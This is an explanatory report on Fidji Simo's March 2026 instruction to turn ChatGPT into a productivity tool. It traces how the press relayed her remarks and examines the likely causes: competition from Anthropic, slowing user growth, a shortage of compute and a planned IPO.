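# Fidji Simo's March 2026 instruction to turn ChatGPT into a productivity tool

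## Who was Fidji Simo, and what was ChatGPT in March 2026?

Fidji Simo is a French-born technology executive who ran the commercial side of OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. In March 2026, as "CEO of Applications", she told a company meeting that OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" toward high-productivity uses. She said it would turn its customers into high-compute users by "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool". The broadcaster CNBC cited a partial transcript of the meeting, and the PYMNTS article *OpenAI Targets Q4 IPO as ChatGPT Pivots to Enterprise Applications* repeated the main phrases.

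In the AI industry, compute means the processing work that specialised chips do when a company trains an AI model or runs it for users. A short question to a chatbot needs little compute, but Simo wanted people to bring longer and harder jobs. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and, according to CNBC, might hold its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares on a stock exchange, by the end of the year.

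### From the Facebook app to OpenAI

Simo comes from a small port city in southern France and was the first in her family, most of them fishermen, to graduate from high school. After a master's degree at the HEC Paris business school, she spent four years at eBay. In 2011 she joined Facebook to help lead advertising in the News Feed, the scrolling list of posts users see when they open the site. Smith (2025), in *Instacart boss Fidji Simo was the first member of her family*, reports that she then worked on Facebook's mobile-advertising products and in 2019 became head of the Facebook app, which covered the News Feed, Marketplace, Groups, video and ads.

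She left in 2021 for Instacart, a grocery delivery service, which she ran for four years and helped take public in September 2023. She joined OpenAI's board of directors in March 2024, when OpenAI (2024) described her as a "consumer technology industry veteran". The description fits, since eBay, Facebook and Instacart all depend on the general public. Selling software to offices had played little part in her career, which gave little reason to expect the direction she set in March 2026.

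Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced Simo's appointment on 7 May 2025, weeks earlier than planned, because of a leak. In his message to staff, which OpenAI (2025) published, he attributed the new post to the company's size. OpenAI had begun as a research lab, become a product company with hundreds of millions of users, and recently started building computing infrastructure as well. Altman wrote that any one of these could be a large company of its own. Fortune (2025) reported that Instacart then named a successor to take over from Simo on 15 August, and that she would stay on as chair of its board. She started at OpenAI in August.

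### What the CEO of Applications controlled

Simo was OpenAI's CEO of Applications. She reported to Altman, who remained CEO of the company and told staff that he would stay closely involved in key decisions. Her division included all of the company's products and business operations, according to Kahn's *OpenAI hires InstaCart CEO Fidji Simo for major leadership role* (2025). Bloomberg's source said it also included finance, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI appoints former Instacart, Meta executive Fidji Simo CEO of Applications* (2025).

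The Verge's *The power shift inside OpenAI* (2025), written at the end of her first week, reported that OpenAI had not settled the reporting lines but expected Simo to oversee most of its roughly 3,000 employees. They included the chief operating officer Brad Lightcap, the chief financial officer Sarah Friar, the chief product officer Kevin Weil, and the heads of software engineering, marketing, policy, legal affairs and personnel. Altman, who told The Verge "I can't run four companies," kept research, compute, safety and the consumer devices that OpenAI was developing with the former Apple designer Jony Ive.

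Simo ran ChatGPT and managed the people who sold it, but Altman's half of the company controlled the chips and data centres. The high-compute users she promised in her March speech would therefore need computing power that his half had to supply.

Simo's first assignments were the mental-health risks of chatbots and a programme to certify workers' AI skills, according to Paoli (2025), in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products*. Hinchliffe (2026), in *Fidji Simo’s medical leave from OpenAI*, credits her with bringing advertising into ChatGPT, introducing ChatGPT Health and starting work on a "superapp", all in under a year. By April 2026, when she went on medical leave, her title had changed to "CEO, AGI deployment" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the industry's loose term for AI with roughly human breadth of ability). In July she said she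 was stepping back from the role (Fortune, 2026).

### ChatGPT's plans and who pays for them

In early 2026 anyone could use ChatGPT for free, within limits, or pay for more. In January OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026) set out three paid plans for individuals. OpenAI sold companies separate plans and charged for each employee with an account.

| Plan | US price per month, early 2026 | Ads | What the customer gets |
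|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Yes | Limited messages, file uploads and images |
| Go | $8 | Yes | Ten times the free allowance of each, and longer memory |
| Plus | $20 | No | Models that reason at length before answering, and the coding tool Codex |
| Pro | $200 | No | The most powerful model and the largest memory |
| Business | $25 or $30 a seat | No | A shared workspace for two or more people, with central billing |
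| Enterprise | By negotiation | No | Stronger security, administration and support for large organisations |

The lower Business price was for customers who committed to a year, according to an OpenAI help page from February 2026. The company has since cut those prices to $20 and $25 and added a Premium seat, with higher usage limits, at $100 or $125, according to its *ChatGPT Business overview*. OpenAI also offered an education plan, likewise without ads.

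Advertising in ChatGPT was new. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a trial from 9 February, limited at first to logged-in adults in the United States on the Free or Go plan. OpenAI said the ads would help pay for the large amount of infrastructure needed to keep those plans fast and reliable. Free users could turn the ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day.

OpenAI also sold to software developers. They reach its models through an API, which lets one program call another, and OpenAI bills them by the token. A token is a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, often a short word or part of a longer one. The company therefore earned money from subscriptions, from a free service that carried ads and shopping, and from metered use through the API. Friar described the business this way in January 2026, in a passage that the analyst firm Constellation Research quotes.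 A developer who uses twice as many tokens pays about twice as much, while a Plus subscriber still pays $20.

Agents are usually the reason somebody uses many more tokens. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using files, websites or programs. If a programmer asks Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to fix a fault, it reads the relevant files, changes some lines, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. The model has to read and write text at every step, whereas a chat about the same fault might take one question and one answer. Codex began as a tool for programmers, though people later used it for other office work as well.

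### The code red of December 2025

Three months before Simo's speech, OpenAI had already been forced to narrow its work once. On Monday 1 December 2025, Altman sent staff a memo declaring a "code red", the highest level on an internal urgency scale, above yellow and orange. "We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," he wrote, in a passage that the technology news site The Information obtained and Fortune (2025) repeated. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited a source who said the memo called for a "surge" to improve the product. Google had declared its own "code red" three years earlier in response to ChatGPT.

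This time the threat came from Google, which in November had released Gemini 3, a model that led several popular rankings and won over many influential users. Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI’s fragile lead in the AI race* that Google's Gemini app had 650 million monthly users, up from 450 million in July, while visits to ChatGPT's website fell from about 6 billion in October to 5.84 billion in November. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million weekly users, and because Google's figure is monthly, the real gap was wider than the two totals suggest. Within two weeks of the memo, Altman told CNBC that Gemini 3 had hurt OpenAI's numbers less than the company had feared (quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after code red push to counter Google's Gemini 3*).

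To free staff to work on ChatGPT, Altman put off advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* and Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* give the same list. Bloomberg wrote more broadly of "autonomous AI agents", but Kahn and colleagues thought that agents were affected less than advertising and shopping, and none of these accounts names Codex among the delayed projects. The pause was still costly, because OpenAI had been counting on several of the postponed products for revenue and aimed to break even by 2030.

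OpenAI's managers described the code red as a way to help the company focus. Simo told reporters it was a way to "define things that can be deprioritized". Lightcap said it was refreshing for "a company that's doing a bazillion things", according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company*. An employee who worked on ChatGPT told Kahn and colleagues, "We were starting to get distracted".

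The company planned for the code red to last eight weeks, ending in late January. A new model, GPT-5.2, came out in mid-December, although Simo said it had been in development for months and the code red had only brought it extra people and attention. OpenAI promoted it as better at spreadsheets, presentations and projects with many steps, so even its response to a popular consumer chatbot was partly aimed at people at work. The advertising delay was short, and the trial was under way ten weeks after the memo.

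### The figures of 27 February 2026

About two weeks before Simo spoke, OpenAI reported in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly active users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers. More than 9 million paying business users, at a far smaller number of firms, relied on it for work. Codex had 1.6 million weekly users, more than three times as many as at the start of the year.

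A weekly active user is anyone who uses the product at least once in a week. Someone who asks for a recipe on Sunday counts the same as someone who drafts contracts in ChatGPT all day, so the figure measures how many people use ChatGPT but not how much they use it. By this measure, OpenAI was doing well. PPC Land (2026) puts the total at 700 million in August 2025, up 200 million in six months, although the Irish broadcaster RTÉ noted that OpenAI's own earlier forecasts had been higher.

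More than nine in ten ChatGPT users paid nothing. ChatGPT had 50 million subscribers and 900 million users, or about one subscriber for every eighteen users. Adding business users brings the paying share to between 6 and 7 per cent. This estimate is rough because OpenAI did not say how far the groups overlap or how many subscribers used ChatGPT every week.

The same announcement included $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. The investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before their investment, or $840 billion with it. Part of the money reportedly came with conditions, which according to RTÉ included an IPO or the achievement of AGI.

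Much of this was for compute, which the industry measures by the electricity the chips draw. OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025, up from 0.6 the year before and 0.2 in 2023, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI’s 2026 focus on practical AI points to enterprise*. The February agreement with Nvidia included 3 gigawatts just for running models for customers, more than OpenAI had used for all purposes in 2025.

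Revenue had risen at nearly the same rate. OpenAI reports annualised revenue, which is one recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so it overstates what a growing company earned over the past year. Annualised revenue had risen from $2 billion in 2023 to about $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, with the last two figures coming from Friar, as reported by Fortune (2026). Muppidi reports in *OpenAI Tops $25 Billion in Annualized Revenue as Anthropic Narrows Gap* that it topped $25 billion early in 2026, or a little over $2 billion a month. Friar argued from the two series that revenue follows compute. They do move together, but three yearly figures are too few to show whether the extra chips brought in the customers or the customers' money paid for the chips.

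Weekly Codex users came closest to Simo's idea of a high-compute user, and their number was the smallest of these figures. For every person who used Codex in a given week, about 560 used ChatGPT.

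## What did Simo tell staff, and how do we know?

At a company-wide meeting in the week before Monday 16 March 2026, Simo told employees that OpenAI could not let side projects distract it and had to get productivity right, above all for businesses. She also said that ChatGPT's 900 million users were to become high-compute users. No full transcript is public. Outsiders know about the speech only from a few journalists who obtained parts of it and from many others who repeated their reports, not always accurately.

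### How the speech reached the press

The Wall Street Journal published its account on 16 March. The Journal had seen Simo's remarks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business*, which summarises the Journal's article and quotes her at some length. The Information reported the speech the same evening. CNBC followed on Tuesday 17 March with quotations from a partial transcript. This report takes CNBC's quotations from PYMNTS and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, which summarised CNBC's article, and from TechSpot (2026), which added one more line from the transcript.

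None of these outlets gives the exact date of the meeting. The Information wrote that Simo had spoken to staff "last week", and PYMNTS used the same words when it summarised CNBC. Both were writing in the week of 16 March, so the meeting fell between 9 and 15 March, most likely on a working day. Axios also wrote "last week", but on 25 March. That would put the meeting in the week of 16 March, but newspapers were already quoting the speech at the start of that week. Axios probably took the phrase from CNBC's article without updating it. The Journal and CNBC were almost certainly describing the same meeting, since the dates match and both say Simo addressed an all-hands.

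OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the quotations. Reuters first published *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (2026) with a warning that it could not verify the Journal's report. In a later version, Arámburo (2026) wrote that OpenAI had declined to comment. PYMNTS asked OpenAI about CNBC's report and got no immediate reply. OpenAI's silence proves little, but Altman did deny a rumour that the company might close its hardware operation, and no outlet reported him disputing the remarks attributed to Simo.

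Most other publications worked from the Journal's article, so the appearance of a quotation in many of them isn't further evidence that Simo said it. At most three newsrooms had their own access to the speech.

### The quotations

| What Simo reportedly said | Who obtained it | Who relayed it |
|---|---|---|
| "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests" | The Wall Street Journal | PYMNTS |
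| OpenAI had to "nail productivity in general and particularly productivity on the business front" | The Wall Street Journal | PYMNTS |
| The success of Anthropic, the rival company behind the Claude models, should be a "wake-up call" | The Wall Street Journal | PYMNTS |
| "We are very much acting as if it's a code red" | The Wall Street Journal | PYMNTS |
| OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" toward high-productivity uses | CNBC | PYMNTS, Axios |
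| It would make its customers high-compute users by "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool" | CNBC | PYMNTS |
| What mattered was "staying focused and executing extremely well" | CNBC | TechSpot |

The Journal and CNBC seem to have quoted different passages of the speech. The Journal quoted Simo on distraction, competition and business customers. CNBC quoted her on ChatGPT and the people who use it, and the outlets that summarised only the Journal do not mention high-compute users. Simo asked for "productivity in general" before she singled out business, and changing what ChatGPT is for affects the hundreds of millions of people who use it at home. Someone who read only the Journal's version could miss this and conclude that OpenAI was turning to companies and losing interest in the public. It is unclear how she divided the speech between business customers and ChatGPT's users.

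The line about 900 million users has the weakest source. Growth Talent's *The Fastest Consumer Product in History*, a page on a recruitment site, quotes Simo as saying that OpenAI's opportunity was to "take those 900 million users and turn them into high-compute users". The page lists CNBC among its sources but gives no date or occasion for the quotation. Elsewhere, it says ChatGPT has 800 million users, which doesn't match the quotation, and that Simo joined OpenAI in May 2025, which is three months too early.

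The quotation is still probably genuine. It continues with the phrase about "transforming ChatGPT into a productivity tool", which PYMNTS independently took from CNBC. The number matches the one OpenAI had published on 27 February. PYMNTS also uses the term "high-compute users" in a paraphrase, and a reporter is unlikely to have made up such an odd expression. But the versions differ on an important point, which is whom OpenAI would convert. PYMNTS wrote "customers", which could mean only those who pay. If Growth Talent has the wording right, Simo meant everybody, including the great majority who paid nothing.

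The Decoder and PYMNTS quote Simo's remark about a code red with opposite meanings. The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to merge ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas browser* (2026) quotes her as saying that "declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense". PYMNTS quotes the whole sentence as "I don't think necessarily declaring codes for everything makes a ton of sense." The Decoder evidently started the quotation too late and left out "I don't think". Only the PYMNTS version fits her statement that the company was acting "as if" it were in a code red.

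Altman's code red in December was a formal order. In March, Simo described the same urgency but said she saw little point in another declaration. Some coverage missed this distinction. Quartz quoted her on acting as if in a code red but left out her remark about another declaration. Kim, Kulp and Mueller wrote in *OpenAI is back to business*, a newsletter from the technology publication Tech Brew, that she had "reiterated" a code red, as if she had renewed Altman's order.

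### What reporters added

Reuters and most other outlets repeated the Journal's summary that OpenAI would refocus on coding and business users, but Simo doesn't mention programming in any of the lines quoted from the meeting. The summary is probably fair. According to PYMNTS, Simo told staff that OpenAI had to recapture its lead among software developers as well as corporate clients, and a few days later she praised Codex in public. Still, the phrase she used, "productivity in general", is broader than coding.

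The claim that OpenAI would stop everything else has less support. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only* described a strategy of business and productivity "to the exclusion of all else". PYMNTS and Axios both wrote that OpenAI would pause all of its side quests. Axios credited this to CNBC, but the phrase "side quests" came from the Journal, so Axios seems to have combined the two reports. They all rely on one sentence, in which Simo warned against being distracted but did not say that every side project would end or which projects she meant.

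There are also a few quoted phrases that may not be Simo's own words. Futurism's *Code Crimson* quotes her as saying that OpenAI was "actively looking at which areas to deprioritize". Reuters uses the same words in a paraphrase of the Journal to describe what particular executives were doing. Kim and colleagues, in the middle of their account of her speech, put quotation marks around OpenAI's habit of trying to "do everything all at once". PYMNTS connects the "do everything" approach with current and former employees, who told the Journal that it sometimes led to a lack of focus and made the strategy hard to grasp. No outlet attributes these complaints to Simo.

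The Information wrote, also in quotation marks, that the company needed to "refocus on business customers" and to cut side quests that "were becoming a distraction". The site was probably quoting its own earlier article rather than Simo, because a reporter would use the past tense to summarise a speech, while Simo was talking about a distraction she thought was still going on.

Reporters also disagreed about why Anthropic's success was a "wake-up call". Gizmodo linked it to Claude's sudden prominence, including that some in the US government believed they could not do without Claude. PYMNTS and Quartz linked it to the developers and companies that had adopted Anthropic's tools. The second explanation is more likely, because it fits Simo's demand for productivity "on the business front". However, only the words "wake-up call" are quoted, and everything around them is paraphrase.

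Growth Talent describes OpenAI's challenge as converting users "from casual chatters" into "high-compute, high-value users who pay and stay". The reference to casual chat is the site's own, and it is the most important addition to Simo's quoted lines for judging what happened to ChatGPT later. In those lines, Simo doesn't contrast chatting with working, say that people should chat less, or mention payment. Her aim could succeed without any fall in casual chat, because someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe in the evening may also have it build a budget spreadsheet at the office, and the spreadsheet could make that person a high-compute user even if the recipes continue.

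### What OpenAI had not yet decided

Simo announced the shift before OpenAI had decided which areas would get less priority. According to Arámburo, she told staff that Altman and Mark Chen, the chief research officer, were still choosing those areas and that employees would hear about the changes in the coming weeks. Arámburo also wrote that executives were "finalizing plans" for the shift, which sounds more settled. Both can be true if OpenAI had decided on the aim but not on what to cut back.

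The choice lay with Altman and Chen, even though Simo ran the company's products, because products and research were not clearly separated. The Decoder noted that the team behind Sora, OpenAI's video generator, belonged to the research department even though it was responsible for one of the company's best-known apps. Simo could not have dealt with a project like that on her own.

Journalists had to guess which projects were side quests. Kim and colleagues suggested several, including the Sora app, the Atlas web browser, ChatGPT Health and the devices that OpenAI was designing with Jony Ive. They qualified their list because the Journal had reported on Sunday 15 March that a sexually explicit "adult mode" for ChatGPT was still going ahead, and Altman had indicated on X that he was not giving up on hardware. Neither project has much to do with office productivity, which is another reason to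 doubt that Simo had ordered an end to everything else.

### Her post on X

Simo confirmed the change of direction publicly on Thursday 19 March, when she replied to a post on X about the Journal's report that OpenAI would combine ChatGPT, Codex and Atlas in a single desktop "superapp". TechSpot quotes her as writing that companies have times when they explore and times when they refocus, and that "both are critical". When new bets start to work, "like we're seeing now with Codex", she wrote, it was very important to "double down on them and avoid distractions". She said she was glad that OpenAI was "seizing this moment".

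Codex was an obvious example. In another post on X, which Quartz cites, Simo said Codex had more than two million weekly users, roughly four times as many as in January.

Simo's reply on X is useful evidence about the meeting because she wrote it under her own name. It does not mention the meeting, but its language is close to the remarks the Journal had quoted three days earlier, in which she told staff not to "miss this moment" by being "distracted". That makes it more likely that the Journal quoted her accurately. In the reply she called exploration "critical" too, so she clearly did not regard the earlier projects as a mistake, although the phrase "side quests" sounds more dismissive.

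The Journal had also seen a memo in which Simo explained the superapp to employees. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reworks Product Strategy Around New Desktop Super App* quotes her as writing, "We realized we were spreading our efforts across too many apps and stacks." (A stack is the set of software layers that an app runs on.) She added that this fragmentation had slowed OpenAI down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted. OpenAI had earlier refused to discuss the change, but by the end of the week a spokesperson had confirmed that Greg Brockman, the company's president, would help with the new product.

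The evidence for Simo's call for focus comes from the speech, a memo and a public post. The promise about high-compute users does not appear in the published passages of the memo or the post, so the evidence for it is still CNBC's partial transcript.

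## Why did OpenAI change direction at that moment?

The one reason Simo gave staff was Anthropic's success. Current and former employees gave the Journal another reason, that OpenAI was running too many projects at once. Reporters added that ChatGPT's growth had slowed and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Both were true, but none of the published remarks from the meeting mentions either, so linking them to the speech is an inference.

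### Anthropic's business customers

Anthropic sells mainly to companies and programmers. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has been on general release since May 2025 and is Codex's main competitor. On 12 February 2026, a month before Simo's speech, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pivots to coding and enterprise as market share declines* (2026) reports that Codex was bringing in just over $1 billion in early 2026. Simo chose Codex as her example of a new bet that was working, but it earned less than half as much as Claude Code.

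In January Anthropic had also released Cowork, which applies Claude Code's abilities to other office work and has add-ons for jobs such as sales, law and finance. Shares in traditional software companies fell around the time these tools came out, as Calcalist's *“Code red”: OpenAI rethinks its all-things-AI strategy* noted. Cowork may have worried OpenAI more than the coding figures did, because it was already close to what Simo wanted ChatGPT to become.

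OpenAI was still the larger company when Simo spoke. Its annualised revenue topped $25 billion at the end of February, while Anthropic's was $14 billion in mid-February and about $19 billion in early March. But Anthropic was growing much faster. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, which would make them equal in about August 2026. The estimated date ranged from February 2026 to April 2027, and both companies expected to grow more slowly than the trend. In early April Anthropic announced annualised revenue of more than $30 billion, and Muppidi judged that it had probably overtaken OpenAI already.

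Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, told staff in a memo that the figure was about $8 billion too high, according to Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026). Amazon and Google sell Claude to their own cloud customers and share the revenue with Anthropic. Dresser argued that the way Anthropic accounted for these sales inflated its total, according to Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds*. If she was right, Anthropic's total was about $22 billion, and it was still behind OpenAI in April. But $22 billion was more than 50% above the total Anthropic had announced in February, so OpenAI had reason to worry either way.

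Tech Newsday also reported that Anthropic held 40 per cent of the enterprise AI market and OpenAI 27 per cent, without saying who made the estimate. The figures came from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that owns part of Anthropic. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) marks Anthropic, but not OpenAI, as a Menlo investment. Anthropic also named Menlo among the investors in its February funding round.

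Menlo surveyed 495 people who make decisions about AI at American companies in November 2025 and asked what share of their AI work ran on each model. It weighted the answers by scale and compared the results with published financial figures. The percentages cover only what companies spend on models through an API, not the accounts they buy for their employees, such as ChatGPT Enterprise. Menlo estimates that API spending was $12.5 billion of the $37 billion that companies spent on generative AI in 2025, or about a third. So "the enterprise AI market" is too broad a name for what Menlo measured, and the survey was four months old by the time of the speech.

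Ramp, which handles cards and bills for other firms, tracks the share of its customers that pay each AI company. *How did Anthropic do it?*, by Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian, reported that OpenAI's share fell by 1.5 percentage points in February, the largest monthly fall Ramp had recorded for any AI company. Among businesses buying AI for the first time, Anthropic won about 70 per cent of direct contests with OpenAI. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* (2026) reported that the gap between the two companies narrowed sharply in March, and Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic moved ahead in April.

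| What the figure measures | Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of companies' spending on models through APIs | 2025 | 40% | 27% | Tully and colleagues |
| The same, for coding | 2025 | 54% | 21% | Tully and colleagues |
| Share of Ramp's business customers who pay the company | February 2026 | 24.4% | About 35% | Ramp |
| The same | March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% | Ramp |
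| The same | April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | Axios |

OpenAI replied that Ramp's sample was too small, and that using it was like extrapolating from a "kid's lemonade stand to the global lemon market". The technology analyst Benedict Evans, who quotes this in his newsletter (Evans (2026)), said he had also wondered about the sample. Ramp also gives a small firm with one subscription the same weight as a large one with thousands. Still, Menlo and Ramp used different methods with different weaknesses, and both found Anthropic gaining quickly. By Menlo's estimates, OpenAI's share was 50 per cent in 2023 and fell by nearly half in two years.

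Competition from Anthropic is the best-supported explanation for the speech, because Simo called Anthropic's success a "wake-up call" and the timing fits. Cowork came out in January, Claude Code's revenue doubled in about six weeks, and OpenAI had its worst month on Ramp's measure just before the meeting.

Kharazian thought Anthropic had risen partly for cultural reasons. He considered Claude Code and Codex roughly comparable, and Codex was cheaper, yet Anthropic had more demand than its chips could serve. He pointed to the backlash against OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of Defense, after which some well-known people said they were using Claude. If he was right, better productivity software would solve only part of OpenAI's problem. Anthropic's chip shortage also created an opportunity for any competitor with enough chips to meet the demand, although no published remark shows that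 Simo was thinking of this when she told staff not to "miss this moment".

### Slower growth at ChatGPT

In the first half of 2025, ChatGPT gained roughly 50 million weekly active users a month, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption*. Growth then slowed. Epoch AI put the total at nearly 800 million in August, while other reports put it at 700 million. Depending on which figure is right, ChatGPT gained between 17 and 33 million users a month from August until February, when OpenAI announced 900 million.

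OpenAI had aimed for ChatGPT to reach one billion weekly active users by the end of 2025. ChatGPT was still only nearing that number seven months after the deadline, according to Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. OpenAI also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026 after Anthropic gained ground in coding and business, according to a Wall Street Journal report of 27 April summarised in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

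Simo and her colleagues must have known in March that they had missed the user target. The missed sales targets are harder to link to the speech, because the Journal's account runs to late April and some of the months with missed targets may have come after the speech. Friar had told other leaders she worried that OpenAI might be unable to pay for future computing if sales did not grow fast enough, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI missed sales, user targets, fueling spending concerns* (2026).

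Meanwhile, Google was catching up. Its parent company, Alphabet, said on its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* that the Gemini app had more than 750 million monthly users, up 100 million from the previous quarter. Kantrowitz (2026) obtained figures from the app-tracking firm Apptopia on daily US users of chatbot mobile apps. ChatGPT's share of these users fell from 69.1 per cent in January 2025 to 45.3 per cent a year later, while Gemini's rose from 14.7 to about 25 per cent.

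ChatGPT was still growing, but OpenAI's problem was that its competitors were growing faster. ChatGPT's market share fell from 69.1 to 45.3 per cent, while Apptopia found that the whole market grew by 152 per cent over the year. If Apptopia measured the market and the shares in the same way, ChatGPT grew by about 65 per cent. Visits to ChatGPT on the web also rose, from 3.8 billion to 5.7 billion.

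Competition from Gemini explains the December code red better than it explains the March speech. If OpenAI's main worry in March had still been losing ordinary users to Google, a turn toward office work would have been a strange response. Simo also doesn't mention Google in any of her quoted remarks.

The slowdown may also have mattered because a company that is adding users more slowly can still grow by getting each one to do more. Claude had far fewer app users than ChatGPT, but in January its users spent an average of 34.7 minutes a day with it, more than any rival's users, according to Apptopia data in Nolan (2026), *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*. This explanation fits well with a plan to turn 900 million people into high-compute users, but it is a guess about OpenAI's reasoning. A later Journal report, summarised in July by Zhao (2026) of the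 Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, blamed the stalled growth for missed revenue targets but said it was Anthropic's lead among businesses that forced OpenAI to turn to coding tools.

### Too many projects for the available chips

The employees who spoke to the Journal said OpenAI's projects interfered with one another. Managers often moved computing resources from one team to another at the last minute, according to Calcalist's summary. A team training a model or preparing a launch falls behind if it suddenly loses chips it had planned to use. Altman had compared the company's approach to betting on a series of startups, but unlike separate startups, which have their own money and equipment, OpenAI's teams all depended on one supply of chips.

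Sora used a lot of compute at a time when every leading AI company was short of it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Sora belonged to research and Altman's half of the company controlled the chips, so Simo could not decide by herself that Codex needed them more.

These complaints came from unnamed people, some of whom had left the company, but Simo's own complaint about fragmentation, in her superapp memo, supports them. Built In's *A Look at OpenAI's 'Side Quests'* argues that rivals pulled ahead while OpenAI was spreading its efforts across new teams and markets.

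OpenAI probably acted in March because Anthropic's results made an old problem urgent. Disorder was a good reason to cut projects, but it doesn't explain the timing. OpenAI had launched Sora's app, the Atlas browser and shopping in ChatGPT during 2025, and its staff were already complaining of distraction at the time of the code red. It had also begun to retreat before Simo spoke. Peers recalled in *OpenAI, Musk and Focus* that The Information had reported about two weeks earlier that OpenAI was giving up its plan to sell goods directly inside ChatGPT.

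Evans cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI still planned to grow from 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of the year, with new staff in every function. OpenAI had more control over hiring than over how soon it got more chips.

### The planned stock market listing

In March, OpenAI had not announced an IPO. When Reuters first reported that the company might file for one in the second half of 2026, at a value of up to $1 trillion, a spokesperson answered, "An IPO is not our focus", according to City AM's *OpenAI eyes $1 trillion IPO as soon as 2026*. The Journal reported that by January OpenAI was holding informal talks with banks, had hired finance executives to prepare and was aiming for the fourth quarter. Nolan (2026) added in *A reported OpenAI IPO later this year may test investor tolerance* that one motive may have been to list before Anthropic. In March, an unnamed source gave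 CNBC the same target but warned that the timing might change, according to PYMNTS.

OpenAI would have to persuade investors to accept years of losses. It did not expect a profit until 2030, while Anthropic had told investors that it might break even in 2028. OpenAI had also reportedly committed to spending $1.4 trillion on data centres by 2033. Nolan cites an HSBC forecast that OpenAI would be $207 billion short of the money it needed by 2030, even if its revenue that year reached $213 billion.

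With costs fixed so far ahead, investors want to know how much money will come in, and contracts with businesses make that easier to forecast. If a company buys 1,000 ChatGPT Business seats for a year at the early 2026 price of $25 per seat per month, OpenAI knows on the first day that it will receive $300,000. A thousand individuals on the $20 Plus plan would pay $240,000 over the year if they all stayed, but they can leave in any month. If one in twenty cancelled each month and nobody replaced them, OpenAI would get about $184,000. The Journal reported in April that OpenAI had trouble keeping subscribers. Businesses also tend to place larger orders, and Axios calls their adoption of AI a key measure for investors.

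Revenue from companies that pay by the token is less steady, because they can use less next month or send the work to Claude. Menlo's figures suggest that many did. Before its IPO, OpenAI needed to show investors that companies would buy its products and remain customers.

There is no direct evidence that the IPO prompted Simo's speech. CNBC reported the speech and the IPO together, which made a connection easy to assume. Calcalist wrote that a possible IPO was adding to the pressure for a sustainable business model, and Axios interpreted even the advertising trial as an attempt to impress potential investors. The assumption is reasonable because some of the money OpenAI raised in February reportedly depended on an IPO or on reaching AGI, and Simo had taken Instacart public. But Anthropic's gains would have given OpenAI good reason to pursue business customers even if it had planned to stay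 private.

### What outside analysts thought

In Tech Brew's *OpenAI’s new main quest is an old one*, two analysts said the move made sense. Arun Chandrasekaran, of the research firm Gartner, said companies offered OpenAI "larger, and predictable revenue" and the return on AI was clearer in coding than elsewhere. Mitch Ashley, of the Futurum Group, thought consumer AI products were quickly becoming interchangeable and lasting revenue would come from businesses. He expected ChatGPT's consumer features to become a way to lead people to the business products.

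Menlo's survey gives Ashley's prediction some support. Menlo estimated that 27 per cent of companies' spending on AI applications began with individual users rather than a central purchasing decision, nearly four times the share for ordinary software. An employee who likes ChatGPT at home may well persuade an employer to pay for it. But OpenAI had the most users in 2025, hundreds of millions of them, and still lost ground to Anthropic, which, according to Kharazian, had spread through engineers and other early enthusiasts.

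Evans was more sceptical. He accepted that OpenAI might concentrate on business productivity and coding but wrote that "we still don't really know" what the right product would look like or what competitive advantage OpenAI could have. In his view, leading AI models are commodities, even though they are very hard to make. He saw the browser, the video app and the rest as attempts to find an advantage that would last longer than a lead in models. If he was right, OpenAI was giving up that search before it had succeeded.

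Kharazian's findings partly contradict this. Businesses paid more for Claude Code even though a similar product cost less, so they evidently did not see models as interchangeable. But in early 2026 they preferred Anthropic, and a preference that depends on fashion can change quickly. Evans may therefore have been wrong that models are commodities and still right that OpenAI had no lasting advantage.

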